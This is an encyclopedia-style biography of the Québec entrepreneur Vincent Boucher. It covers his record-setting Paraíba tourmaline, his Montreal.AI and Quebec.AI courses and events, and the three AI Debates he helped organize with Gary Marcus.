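# Vincent Boucher, founder of Montreal.AI and organizer of the AI Debates

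## Career before Montreal.AI

Vincent Boucher is a Québec entrepreneur who heads Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI. Montreal.AI runs courses, events and debates on artificial intelligence and also calls itself a research company. Quebec.AI is a private corporation that Boucher now presents as an enterprise for "sovereign AI", meaning that the country, region or institution using the AI keeps control of its data, infrastructure and operation. Readers of AI news most likely know him from the AI Debates, three public events that Montreal.AI organized on 23 December in 2019, 2020 and 2022. Boucher moderated the first, between the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and organized the other two with Marcus.

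A few terms from those debates recur in his story. Deep learning means using data to train a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network has formed its own internal representations, so nobody has to define in advance what a face or a verb looks like. A hybrid system combines such a network with explicit symbols and rules that a programmer can read. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at about the human level, though researchers disagree about where that level lies. Mila, the Montréal AI research institute that Bengio founded, hosted the first debate but is separate from Montreal.AI.

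Before the debates, other people who wrote about Boucher rarely mentioned AI. They wrote mostly about a very large gemstone, and also about his aerospace background.

### Education and the Canadian Space Agency

On an older version of his personal site, Boucher lists a bachelor's degree in theoretical physics (1996), which he says he completed in one year, and master's degrees in government policy analysis (1998) and aerospace engineering (2000). He also claims to have won a 1993 competition of Québec's professional order of chemists in 29 minutes, with the first perfect score in the competition's history.

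A newspaper story supports the fields of study, though not the dates. In October 2009 the Montreal *Gazette* described Boucher as holding degrees in physics, political science and aerospace engineering, in a story later reprinted by the jewellery blogger Robyn Hawk. "Political science" is presumably a loose rendering of government policy analysis. The reporter had just met Boucher and may well have taken the list from him, so the story is weaker confirmation than a university record would be. His gemstone firm, in an undated press release by Billionaire Business Enterprises, and Montreal.AI, on a page called *MONTRÉAL.AI SPACE*, list the same three degrees and add that the engineering degree was in space technology. The account is at least consistent across the years, but none of these sources names a university.

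A different Vincent Boucher earned a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal in 2010 with a thesis on ferromagnetic materials. The organizer of the AI Debates lists two master's degrees and no doctorate.

After his studies, Boucher provided management consulting for the Canadian Space Agency from 2000 to 2002, by his own account on the older site. Hawk's reprint instead describes him as a "former Canadian Space Agency employee", though the newspaper may have shortened the description. Some link to the agency seems likely in either case, because *MONTRÉAL.AI SPACE* cites a profile of him, titled "Shooting Stars", in the agency's employee newsletter. These accounts don't describe his projects, so they give no basis for calling him a space scientist or an engineer on a particular mission.

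The newsletter profile is one of a few early press items about Boucher that he still collects. His older site lists a piece by Nathalie Petrowski in the Montréal daily *La Presse*, with a headline that translates as "An exceptional (young) man", and one from the *Journal de Montréal* that presents him as an aerospace "brain". It also lists an appearance with the host Anne-Marie Dussault on the Télé-Québec programme *Québec plein écran*. His newer press page, *Press & Media*, adds a Radio-Canada interview with Patrice Lécuyer. Boucher doesn't date any of these items. The headlines, and the placement of the coverage on the older site directly after the agency years, suggest the period around 2000, when his youth, three degrees and link to the space programme made him a good subject for human-interest stories.

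### Billionaire Business and the Paraíba tourmaline

According to the *Gazette*, as reprinted by Hawk, Boucher founded a company called Billionaire Business in 2000 with his own money. He says he also began consulting for the Space Agency that year. He spent the firm's first seven years researching the international market in precious stones, which the newspaper put at $200 billion, and began buying gems around 2007. He planned to make the firm as well known for coloured gemstones as De Beers is for diamonds. He called his stock of gems the Planetary Collection.

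The story does not mention AI, although Boucher dates the founding of both Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI to 2003, in the middle of those seven years.

A single stone, a Paraíba tourmaline, brought the reporter to a jewellery shop on Crescent Street. Tourmalines are a fairly common family of minerals, but in the Paraíba variety, named after the Brazilian state, traces of copper and manganese produce a vivid, almost neon blue-green. Large specimens are very rare, and Boucher's weighed 191.87 carats, a little over 38 grams. He named it the Ethereal Carolina Divine Paraiba. The *Gazette* reported that the Gemological Institute of America, the best-known authority in the field, had certified it that June.

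Boucher probably bought the tourmaline in spring 2009, though sources disagree on the date. Raymond Lee Jewelers' *Worlds Largest Paraiba Tourmaline*, a retailer's article, puts the purchase in April 2010 and the institute's certification in June 2010. But Boucher had already shown the stone to the *Gazette* in October 2009 and told its reporter that he had owned it for six months. That implies he bought it in April 2009, and the certification month matches too, so both of the retailer's dates are probably a year late. EraGem's *The Ethereal Carolina Divine Paraiba Tourmaline*, a jeweller's blog post from 2019, gives May 2009. According to Luxurious Magazine's *The Paraiba Star of the Ocean Jewels Necklace*, Boucher introduced the stone to the market in 2009.

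At the time of the *Gazette* interview, Boucher did not yet have the Guinness record but expected to get it. The existing record-holder weighed just under 52 carats, and he hoped to appear in the 2011 edition of the book. Billionaire Business Enterprises later announced that Guinness World Records had certified the stone as the largest cut Paraíba tourmaline. By 2013 the jewellery trade press was reporting the record as fact, in National Jeweler's *World's largest Paraiba tourmaline set in necklace* and Jewellery Business' *World's largest Paraiba tourmaline unveiled*, but both magazines were covering the launch of a necklace and had little reason to check it.

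It is less clear whether the stone is still the largest. The trade site IDEX Online calls it the largest polished Paraíba in existence, but the jewellery journalist Katerina Perez, revisiting her 11-year-old article about it in *Writing Adventures*, says that a larger Paraíba is now known. Both might be true if the larger stone is uncut, but it is safer to say that the stone received the Guinness title than that it still holds it.

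#### What the stone is worth

Boucher declined to tell the *Gazette* what he had paid for the tourmaline. The *Gazette* printed a valuation of between $25 million and $125 million without naming an appraiser, and later articles repeated it. Raymond Lee Jewelers attributes the valuation to experts in the jewellery industry, while *World's Largest Paraiba Tourmaline Unveiled*, in the trade magazine *JCK*, cites "published reports".

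In its press release, Billionaire Business Enterprises reasoned that a fine Paraíba can cost a five-figure sum in US dollars per carat, and that a record-breaker should bring at least ten times as much per carat. The published range of $25 million to $125 million fits that rule. At 191.87 carats, it works out to about $130,000 to $650,000 a carat, which is ten times a five-figure price of roughly $13,000 to $65,000. The valuation can therefore be reached without any appraisal, by multiplying an ordinary price by ten, though this does not prove that it came from the firm.

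Ordinary market prices suggest a lower value. IDEX Online puts Paraíbas of more than ten carats at $30,000 to $60,000 a carat, which would make a stone of this weight worth about $5.8 million to $11.5 million. The comparison is crude, since the price per carat rises with size and there is no record of sales for stones this big. IDEX also says the width of the $25 million to $125 million range shows how hard such a gem is to price, because so few large ones have come to auction.

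In 2013 Boucher had the Montréal jeweller Kaufmann de Suisse set the tourmaline in a necklace, the "Paraiba Star of the Ocean Jewels". The firm's president, Moneca Kaufmann, gave it a marine theme, with gold coral branches, turtles, seahorses and an octopus, and hung the tourmaline beneath a yellow diamond of more than ten carats. The firm unveiled the necklace on 18 October 2013 and showed it by appointment at the Baselworld trade fair the following spring, with a sale planned for 2014. In January 2015 the lifestyle writer Janet Walker (2015), in *Europe's Newest Royal*, still described it as touring ahead of an auction and gave its value as $25 million to $150 million.

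Angela Magnotti Andrews of EraGem asked Billionaire Business what had happened to the necklace. On 27 October 2019, two months before the first AI Debate, staff replied that the firm had cancelled the 2014 auction and that Boucher still owned the whole stone. The firm's earlier release had named the company, not Boucher personally, as owner of the Planetary Collection.

Boucher's wealth is unknown. Walker and EraGem call him a billionaire, a word that appears in his company's name, but neither offers evidence about his finances. The top of the valuation range is only an eighth of a billion dollars, for an asset that he had not sold and whose purchase price he kept private.

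### The OpenAI Gym claim

Boucher's first AI-related activity that outsiders can partly check dates from 2016. On the older site, he writes that he "generally ranked first worldwide on the OpenAI Gym" that year, under the username ceobillionaire, which looks like a reference to his job at the gemstone firm.

OpenAI, the AI company that later made ChatGPT, released Gym as a free toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step the program chooses an action, and its surroundings, called the environment, return a new observation and a numerical reward. A run continues until the task ends, and over many runs the program is trained to collect as much total reward as possible. Gym gave researchers a common set of environments for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, playing Atari games, playing Go on a small board and making simulated robots walk.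 Before Gym, small differences in how research groups set up a task had made published results hard to compare.

Gym also had a website where anyone could upload results. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, described a scoreboard of users' submissions for each environment. They said their aim was to get people to share code and ideas, not to hold a contest, and they asked users to write up their methods so that others could reproduce them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had chosen not to create "traditional leaderboards", because a person can tune a program to one task, or write the solution by hand, and score well without having found a technique that works on other tasks.

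Neither document describes an overall ranking of users across all the tasks, so Boucher's "first worldwide" most likely means that he ranked at or near the top of many separate scoreboards. That would have taken real work with the software. It would be weaker evidence of research ability, since Gym had no hidden test to catch over-tuned programs, and Brockman and colleagues noted that enough computing power can raise a final score regardless of the method's quality.

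The *Leaderboard* page of OpenAI Gym's wiki, which replaced the original scoreboards, provides some outside evidence. An entry under the name "MontrealAI" ranks third of 19 on a task called Acrobot. In this task, a program controls a hanging two-part arm with a motor only at the middle joint, and has to swing the free end up to a set height as quickly as possible. It loses a point for each time step, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better. MontrealAI's best average over 100 attempts was −60.82, against −59.31 for second place and −42.37 for first. The entry has no write-up or video attached.

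The name suggests that the entry probably belongs to Boucher or someone working with him, though the wiki does not identify the person. The result is good for a small standard problem, but it cannot confirm his claim about 2016, because anyone can edit the wiki, its volunteers had copied over only some of the older results, and the two better scores may date from after that year. The name ceobillionaire does not appear in the tables for Acrobot, the lunar lander or the walking robot. The wiki also supports OpenAI's worry about rankings, since the top entry for Mountain Car, another small control problem, needed no training because its author had supplied a ready-made formula. Even if a claim to have ranked first is true, readers need to know the method to judge the result, and Boucher's site gives only the rank.

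Two pages on his newer site outline his career without mentioning the gemstones, which occupied him for at least a decade and brought him most of his press in those years. On *Provenance*, he describes an "unusual history" that shows continuity from aerospace to AI and public debate. On *Press & Media*, he offers journalists a similar outline.

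## Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI: organization, courses and events

Boucher is president of both Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI, and for years he described them mainly by their ambitions. As of April 2024, his description of Montreal.AI on his older site, *Vincent Boucher*, was of a research company "developing the most significant technology, ever". He called Quebec.AI "the most ambitious project in Quebec history" and said it aimed to make Québec the world leader in AI by 2030.

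By 2026 Boucher had given Quebec.AI and Montreal.AI separate roles. On the *Institutions* page of his newer site, he directs companies and public bodies to Quebec.AI, the business, and assigns debate, education and the public archive to Montreal.AI. In practice the roles overlap. Montreal.AI has advertised its own consulting on *MONTRÉAL.AI Consulting and Solutions*, and its 2026 home page, *We Choose to Ascend with AGI*, is largely about software that would let AI agents take on paid work through Ethereum, a public blockchain, or ledger kept jointly by many computers.

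On *Press & Media*, Boucher describes Quebec.AI as a private corporation incorporated in Québec. He lists himself as both its president and its "DPO" (presumably data protection officer). Holding both roles suggests a small firm, but he gives no staff numbers. He calls Montreal.AI a company without specifying its legal form.

The names Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI are easily confused with Mila's. Quebec.AI's long name is "Québec Artificial Intelligence", and the Government of Canada (2024) referred to Mila as "Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute". Mila has announced a $36 million grant from the Québec government. The research organization CIFAR counts it among Canada's three national AI institutes, with Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, but neither of Boucher's organizations has that status.

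### The 2003 founding date

Boucher gives 2003 as the founding year of both organizations, but the best-documented thing he founded that year is a charity, the Intelligence Foundation. The Foundation says that Québec's Inspector General of Financial Institutions issued its letters patent, the document that creates a non-profit corporation, on 24 April 2003, and that the federal tax agency recognized it as a charity on 1 September 2004. *Fondation Intelligence / Intelligence Foundation*, a listing on the donation site CanadaHelps, supports its current status and shows the same charity number and Montreal.AI's address. The listing gives no founding date, so the Foundation is still the only source given for 2003, but the exact date and named public office make its claim easy to check.

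Boucher offers no such detail for the two companies. His fact sheet lists Quebec.AI as "Established 2003" but gives no incorporation date or registration number. Québec's enterprise register, kept by the Registraire des entreprises, records when each enterprise was created, so it could settle the matter. Searches turned up no entry for either company, but this is weak evidence against the date because a company's legal name can differ from its trading name.

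The timeline on Montreal.AI's home page lists nothing between the founding in 2003 and Boucher's OpenAI Gym results in 2016. Boucher spent much of that time on gemstones. The next entry is the 2017 disclosure of a "Multi-Agent AI DAO", a scheme for AI agents to coordinate through a blockchain. The earliest dated teaching material is from April 2019.

One possible explanation is that he dates the AI organizations from the start of the Foundation. The Foundation's stated purpose is to educate and encourage "the people who will shape the 21st Century", and Montreal.AI later used nearly the same phrase for its mission, adding "with AI". The Foundation's AI projects, which it describes as in preparation, also came later. They include Saraswati AI, an AI teacher meant for 100 million people, and a national programme with Quebec.AI and Montreal.AI to spread humanitarian uses of AI. The technical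 plans cannot date from 2003, because they mention OpenAI Gym, which dates from 2016, and transformers, a neural network design from 2017.

The 2003 date is credible for the charity but unconfirmed for the companies. Boucher may well have registered a company or begun using the names that year. However, nothing found so far shows either organization doing AI work before the late 2010s.

### What the courses taught

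Montreal.AI's main course for the general public was "Artificial Intelligence 101", a live webinar in English with Boucher as the keynote speaker. *Montréal.AI Academy*, the organization's teaching page, describes it as a 75-minute tutorial for newcomers. *MONTRÉAL.AI Events* lists one session on Saturday 13 March 2021, from 10:00 to 11:30 a.m. Eastern time, with interaction among the students.

The syllabus had four parts:

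- **Getting started:** running code on a cloud service or on one's own computer.
- **Deep learning:** basic neural networks, networks for images, networks for sequences, and learning without labelled examples.
- **Autonomous agents:** evolution strategies, deep reinforcement learning, self-play and meta-learning (training a model to learn new tasks quickly).
- **Environments:** OpenAI Gym and two similar toolkits, DeepMind Lab and Unity ML-Agents.

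That is 13 topics in 75 minutes, or less than six minutes each, before subtracting time for the opening and closing remarks. A newcomer could have come away with an overview of the field and a list of things to try, but could hardly have learned to build any of them.

The written companion, the "VIP AI 101 CheatSheet", goes into more depth. Its stated purpose is "entrusting all sentient beings with powerful AI tools". Boucher's *MONTRÉAL.AI Academy* is the "AI for Artists" edition, dated 24 April 2019. The website of Jeremy Tammik, who is outside Montreal.AI, has a copy.

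Its deep learning section starts with what the layers of a network represent. In an image network, the early layers respond to edges, later ones to patterns of edges, and still later ones to parts and whole objects. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The artists' edition then covers generative adversarial networks at length. In these, two networks train against each other, one producing fakes and the other estimating whether a sample is real. Boucher borrows the inventors' comparison with counterfeiters and police, in which the fakes become harder to detect as each side improves. He links to programs that use the method to make faces, caricatures and audio.

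The section on agents has more mathematics. It defines the return, the quantity that a reinforcement learning program tries to maximize, as

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The sheet next defines Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s. Given the exact Q, the agent would only have to pick the action with the highest value. Deep Q-learning, which DeepMind used on Atari games, trains a network to estimate Q.

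Boucher also covers two ways to skip that estimate. Policy gradient methods run the agent for a while, then raise the probability of the actions that led to high rewards and lower that of the others. Evolution strategies, which he calls a "guess and check" process, make small random changes to the network's parameters, test which ones score better, and shift the parameters slightly in that direction.

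Most of this is standard material, and the sheet is openly a compilation of other people's diagrams, code and aphorisms. Some of the claims are too strong. On the academy page, Montreal.AI presents the universal approximation theorem as showing that a network with one hidden layer can solve "any given problem" if it has enough parameters. The theorem is about approximating continuous functions over a bounded range, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters or that the result will work on new data. The cheat sheet nonetheless advises readers, when in doubt, to "just feed the (raw) data to a deep neural network". It also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as proof that algorithms matter much more than large amounts of data and computation, although the program played millions of games against itself on specialized hardware.

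The academy's reading list is more cautious than the teaching text. It includes work by M. Mitchell Waldrop and François Chollet on the limits of deep learning, a central question in the first AI Debate, held eight months after the cheat sheet appeared. It also has a substantial set of texts on AI safety, including Nick Bostrom's paper on the motives of superintelligent agents, a DeepMind proposal for training agents on human preferences, and a multi-author report on malicious uses of AI.

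#### Courses for other audiences

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI Gym 101" was a more specialized webinar for people new to that subject. Montreal.AI scheduled it for 13 February 2021, four weeks before the general course and in the same Saturday morning slot. The announcement has no separate syllabus, but such an introduction would normally cover the return, Q-learning and policy gradients, which Boucher had already covered in the cheat sheet.

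Montreal.AI offered "Chief AI Officers: C-Level AI", an online talk for chief executives, managing directors and "Captains of Industry". Its subject was board-level strategy, in particular what Montreal.AI calls the "Emerging Rules of the AI-First Era". Boucher said he wanted more chief AI officers with the skills to produce breakthroughs and economic growth for large companies and governments. The advertisement describes a keynote and has no date or list of topics, so it is hard to tell how much participants would have learned. Montreal.AI also offered businesses custom training.

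Boucher's most recent teaching project is the Foundation's free public programme on AI safety literacy. Fondation Intelligence's *Résolution du conseil d’administration* (2025), a board resolution dated 17 December 2025, sets up the programme and puts him in charge of it, though the signature lines are blank in the posted copy. Fondation Intelligence's *Littératie en sécurité de l’IA* (2025), the slides for its webinar, lists Boucher and the Foundation's vice-president, Stéphanie Tessier, as hosts and gives 22 December as the planned recording date. The slides don't show whether the recording went ahead.

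Unlike AI 101, this course teaches people to judge an AI system rather than build one, using a four-step method. Participants first write down what they want and don't want from the system. They then choose test scenarios, including at least one difficult case, and set criteria such as accuracy, caution and privacy. Finally, they decide whether the system is acceptable, acceptable with safeguards, or unacceptable. For example, a public library considering a chatbot might test it with a question about opening hours and a request for another borrower's records, and accept it only if staff can review its answers.

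Later modules cover keeping records of tests, handling incidents, and the difference between an explanation and evidence. One rule, in translation, is "A convincing answer is not proof." An optional module on superintelligence contains no predictions and distinguishes what a system can do from the tools, permissions and supervision that people give it. The advice in these slides to check the output is better for most of the public than the cheat sheet's instruction to feed their data to a network.

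### Communities and the Montreal.AI Club

Montreal.AI claims to have created the largest AI community in Canada. The claim appears on its academy page, beside a link to a Facebook group, and on Boucher's older site, beside an invitation to join a "volunteer squad". Neither has a member count, and it isn't clear whether "community" means Facebook members, volunteers or everyone who follows the organization online, so its size can't be compared with that of other groups.

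The size of the volunteer squad is also hard to estimate, since Boucher names no members and describes no particular duties. The Foundation also recruits volunteers, including fundraisers to seek large gifts and grants, and "officers" who may take part in its "festive and promotional events".

Montreal.AI offered a "Lifetime Genesis Membership" in its Montreal.AI Club as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique blockchain entry that records which digital wallet holds an item. The token's holder can prove membership without the club keeping a list of names, and can usually sell it. The events page has no price, benefits or number of members, so the offer doesn't show that the club became active.

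### Events held and events announced

Montreal.AI's account on the ticketing site Eventbrite lists 29 past events and no upcoming ones. This suggests sustained activity, but a listing doesn't prove that an event took place. The three AI Debates certainly did, as recordings and press coverage show. The two webinars of early 2021 probably did too, since they had fixed times, ticket pages and instructions for joining, and Boucher had the teaching material ready.

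The evidence that the Quebec AI Symposium took place is much weaker. Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI advertised it for 10 June 2021, from 9:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m., as a way to stimulate research and business in Québec. They also advertised a mixer for AI companies, governments and universities from 5:30 to 7:30 p.m. that day, perhaps as the symposium's reception. Both announcements still listed "Details To Be Announced" instead of a location, and searches found no report of either event. The COVID-19 pandemic would also have made a large in-person gathering difficult at the time. Most likely neither event happened as advertised, although a small or online version could have left little trace.

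A separate event, the Montreal AI Symposium, did take place and is easy to mistake for it. *More than 1000 Attendees at the Virtual Edition of the Montreal AI Symposium*, a Mila staff article by Brigitte Tousignant, describes a day-long online conference that drew more than 1,000 registrants.

Montreal.AI's events page also has headings for a salon, a press dinner, an ambassadors' dinner, a philanthropic gala and an orchestra that would play "superhuman symphonies". None has a date or a venue, so they look like plans or hopes.

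Montreal.AI promised the first international auction devoted to fine AI art, citing the $432,500 that Christie's got for an AI-generated work in October 2018, and said it was "getting ready" for the first sale. There is no sign that the auction took place, but Montreal.AI did put art online. Its collection on OpenSea, a large NFT marketplace, launched in February 2021 and has 556 items (*MONTREAL.AI*, 2021). In *Opening the Doors to the Crypto AI Art Movement*, Montreal.AI says the collection pioneered a market for "Crypto AI Art".

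The works are spread over a number of wallets, but some of the collection may never have left Montreal.AI's own circle. One of the larger holders, with 24 items, uses the name club.agi.eth, and Boucher says he controls agi.eth, the root of that name. The list of holders also doesn't show who bought a work and who received one as a gift.

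## How the three AI Debates were organized

Outsiders, including reporters, speakers and viewers, have written far more about the AI Debates than about any of Montreal.AI's other events. This makes Boucher's part in the debates easier to check than most of his career.

### The origin of the first debate

In April 2019, Bengio and Marcus spoke on the same stage at World Summit AI Americas, a Montréal conference that drew 955 people. Both thought deep learning was missing something, but they disagreed about what to add. According to Synced's *Bengio and Marcus at World AI Summit in Montréal*, Bengio said that machine learning models "cheat" by relying on superficial patterns in their data, which leaves them vulnerable to examples unlike those they trained on. The next day, Marcus granted that deep learning could recognize objects, faces and speech, but he urged researchers to "stop looking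 for silver bullets".

The argument was rougher on Twitter, where Marcus had been needling deep learning researchers since accusing them of an "imperialist" attitude in December 2018. He also pressed Yann LeCun of Facebook, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, to say whether older, rule-based AI still had a place. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, treats the December 2019 debate as the culmination of this year-long feud.

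The announcement, preserved in Pressenza's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI*, was friendlier. It presented both men as agreeing that the field might benefit if they set out where they agreed and disagreed. It also called the debate "a sequel" without explaining what came before.

One candidate is the April summit. Another is a 2017 debate between Marcus and LeCun at New York University, moderated by the philosopher David Chalmers. Marcus remembers it in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* as "very civilized". The 2017 event seems more likely because it was an actual debate, but this remains a guess because Bengio wasn't in it. The host of an online watch party also connected the two debates, planning in the forum thread *Let's Watch the Marcus / Bengio AI Debate* to screen the 2017 one as a warm-up. No source found so far shows who proposed the Montréal debate,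 or whether Boucher approached the two men or they approached him.

### 2019: Bengio and Marcus at Mila

Mila hosted the debate between Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on Monday 23 December 2019. Admission was free, and the organizers streamed the event worldwide. They had first announced a 7:00 p.m. start but moved it to 6:30, which made room for two hours. *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (Smith, 2020) reports that each man gave a short presentation, then they talked with each other and took questions from the audience.

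Boucher moderated the debate, according to Montreal.AI's page for the event, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*. Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, also describe it as "mediated by Vincent Boucher". Marcus (2020) wrote *The Next Decade in AI* partly as a reflection on the debate. In the paper, he credits Boucher with organizing the event and thanks him for comments on a draft.

Smith found common ground between Marcus and Bengio on hybrid systems, but differences over terminology and the history of the methods. The remaining technical disagreement was about how a machine should reason. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), a review of research on hybrid systems, quotes Marcus as calling it "unrealistic" to expect one monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning. Bengio replied that a system could reason step by step "while staying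 in a deep learning framework".

Marcus's paper illustrates the problem with a simple neural network that has to learn to copy its input. It trains on four-digit binary numbers that all end in zero, such as 0010 and 1010. The network then correctly copies new numbers that also end in zero, such as 1110. But given 0011, it typically returns 0010, because the last digit was always zero in training. A person sees the rule after a few examples, and a programmer could write it in one line. Marcus wanted AI to have explicit operations of this kind, together with stored knowledge and an internal model of the world.

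Marcus quotes Bengio acknowledging that current systems generalized poorly beyond their training data. But Bengio's proposed remedies were new kinds of neural networks, including ones that infer causes from how data change and ones that divide their work among modules. Marcus was "quite sympathetic" to both ideas but doubted that they would be enough.

Much of the dispute was therefore about what "deep learning" means. Marcus's criticism mostly doesn't apply if the term covers any trainable network, including one with modules for reasoning. Bengio had already conceded much of that criticism for the plainer layered networks that dominated the 2010s.

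Marcus and Bengio went on arguing in writing over Christmas. Marcus published a post-mortem on 26 December under the subtitle "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio responded the same day. On 27 December Marcus replied that a research programme is not a set of techniques, and Bengio posted his own definition of deep learning. Marcus returned to terminology on 1 January. Montreal.AI collected these exchanges on the event page with both men's slides and reading lists, so readers can still follow the argument in order. This useful record probably did as much as the evening itself to sustain interest in the debate.

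Later academic papers mention the debate, which is rare for an event run by a small private organizer. According to the 2022 review, interest in hybrid research rose sharply, "spurred by this discussion" and by the success of deep learning, which had made its limits clearer. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), another survey, lists it among the influential debates after which such research "gained renewed importance". Both reviews are by people who work on hybrid systems, and a rise in papers after a debate doesn't show that the debate caused it. Luis Lamb, who co-wrote *Neurosymbolic AI*, was to speak at the second debate, and his co-author Artur d'Avila Garcez at the third.

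### 2020: three panels online

For the second debate, on 23 December 2020, Marcus became moderator and co-organizer. Boucher opened the event and then handed over to Marcus, according to the Dukakis Institute's partial repost of ZDNet's *AI Debate 2*. Bengio did not take part. The online event was titled "Moving AI Forward: An Interdisciplinary Approach", and Montreal.AI's page for it, *AI DEBATE 2*, lists 16 speakers on three panels.

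Based on the biographies in Futurium's announcement, *Moving AI Forward*, nine of the 16 people invited worked mainly in computer science or AI, three in psychology, and three in or close to neuroscience. The other, Ryan Calo, was a law professor. The group included the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning.

Much of the technical discussion continued the 2019 argument. Lamb proposed combining logic with machine learning, and Pearl argued that a system needs some knowledge of the world before it can learn much from data. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said that deep learning could solve a dataset without solving the underlying task. She considered common sense one of the missing pieces and thought bigger models might not supply it. VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI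 in 2021* quotes her as saying, "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it."

The third panel was devoted to the new subject, trust. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist who studies how people form beliefs, argued that a biased system treats some people unfairly and also changes what its users believe, sometimes irreparably, so that the bias persists in them. Synced's *The debate of the next decade* (2020) reports that she called the present "a terrifying time for ethics in AI". She was referring in particular to Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who had led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

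Mitchell was on the same panel. She argued that no algorithm is neutral, because people's values enter through the training data, the system's structure, the later processing and the output. She recommended that developers think through the consequences at every stage and that teams include people of varied backgrounds from the start. Calo's talk, "Artificial Intelligence Policy: Not Just A Matter of Principles", added a legal perspective. The panel was well timed, and Mitchell could speak about the Google dispute as an insider.

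#### Audience figures

Montreal.AI says on *MONTRÉAL.AI Events* that people reserved 5,225 tickets for the 2019 debate. ZDNet reports that Marcus gave a figure of 30,000 for that debate while opening the 2020 event. Both figures could be right, because anyone could watch the stream without a ticket. But ZDNet doesn't specify whether Marcus meant separate viewers, total views or something else, and he was promoting the series at the time.

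Marcus said that 3,500 people had registered in advance for the 2020 debate. That figure is best compared with the 5,225 reservations, which suggests that registrations fell by about a third. ZDNet also reported that 348 people were watching live on Facebook at the start, but that excludes anyone who watched elsewhere or joined late. No audience figure was found for 2022.

### 2022: the AGI debate

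ZDNet had described the debates as a planned annual event, but Montreal.AI's numbered series includes none from 2021. The third took place online on 23 December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Boucher and Marcus organized it, and Marcus moderated again.

Montreal.AI planned two and a half hours for the third debate, but it ran for about three and a half, according to Marcus (2022) in *An epic AI Debate*. Montreal.AI never replaced the "TBA" beside the speakers and panels on its own page, *AI DEBATE 3*. The finished programme, on a separate events site under the same title, lists 16 speakers on five panels: cognition and neuroscience, common sense, architecture, ethics and morality, and policy. Marcus and Boucher later published the speakers' "backstage" Zoom chat, a small sign that they were still working closely three years after the first debate.

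Two of the five panels dealt with ethics and policy. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave one talk on how to build AGI and another on what bad actors might do with it. He called preventing such misuse one of "the most important questions facing humanity". Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of Parliament, doubted that her fellow legislators were prepared for what AI would bring and wondered whether they could put party differences aside long enough to make policy.

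Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and AI researcher, who Marcus says is often far more optimistic than he is, gave the most specific warning. Lee said he could usually imagine a technical fix for the harms of an AI product, but not for misinformation that a company aims at each person individually. The large platforms earn money from clicks and attention, so their interests conflict with their users'. Lee also feared that hostile groups would use the same tools to disrupt elections. *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022), a blog post with long excerpts from Tiernan Ray's article, quotes him calling this "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters.

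Garcez made a related point about Brazil, where he was born. Stevenson (2023), in a report for City, University of London, quotes his view that recent attacks on democracy there came from disinformation and that current AI could greatly increase such disinformation. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked whether AI should assist workers more and replace them less. Angela Sheffield, of the security start-up Raft, asked how officials should regulate systems that were not yet general.

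#### What the speakers thought AI could not do

No speaker thought that the AI of 2022 was close to AGI, according to Marcus, and only Clune and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep learning pioneer, were notably optimistic about current methods. Dileep George of DeepMind compared scaling up neural networks to developing airships, which had once seemed to be outpacing aeroplanes. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's *Jeopardy!*-winning Watson project, found the language model GPT-3 remarkable but "ultimately unsatisfying" because it gave outputs without reasons. The linguist Noam Chomsky saw no scientific value in such systems. He argued that they could learn any language, including ones no human could, and so revealed nothing about human language in particular. *AI DEBATE 3* (2023), a blog post, objected that nobody had shown that these systems could learn any language.

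Clune put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%. He defined it as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work" and thought existing methods could achieve it. Marcus replied that he would take the bet.

The speakers were right about the AI of 2022, but four years later several of their doubts about scaling look much weaker. As of late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both require much of the abstraction and reasoning that Marcus and others thought current approaches might never produce. OpenAI has also reached GPT-6, the last model on Choi's list.

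Clune's forecast has so far been more accurate than most of the scepticism around it, but his bet is still open because mathematics and programming are a small part of all paid work and he has until 2030. Supporters of hybrid systems can also claim some credit, because neural networks are now often combined with conventional software that applies exact rules, such as proof checkers.

### How well the format worked

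Only the first event was a debate in the ordinary sense. In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, gigasquid, a viewer who enjoyed the second event, wrote that it was "not really a debate" but "more of a showcase of ideas". Each speaker had three minutes. Pearl evidently found this too short, because within days he published a script of the talk he would have given with twice the time. *AI DEBATE 2* links to the script.

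Three minutes can be enough to introduce an idea. Choe (2020), in *AI debate 2*, thought the talk by Ken Stanley, an old friend, was short but full of ideas. Sixteen such talks take 48 minutes, which should have left about two hours of the scheduled three for discussion. The number of speakers was a greater difficulty than the length of the talks. The first panel had seven speakers and roughly an hour, so each of them would have had under six minutes of discussion time.

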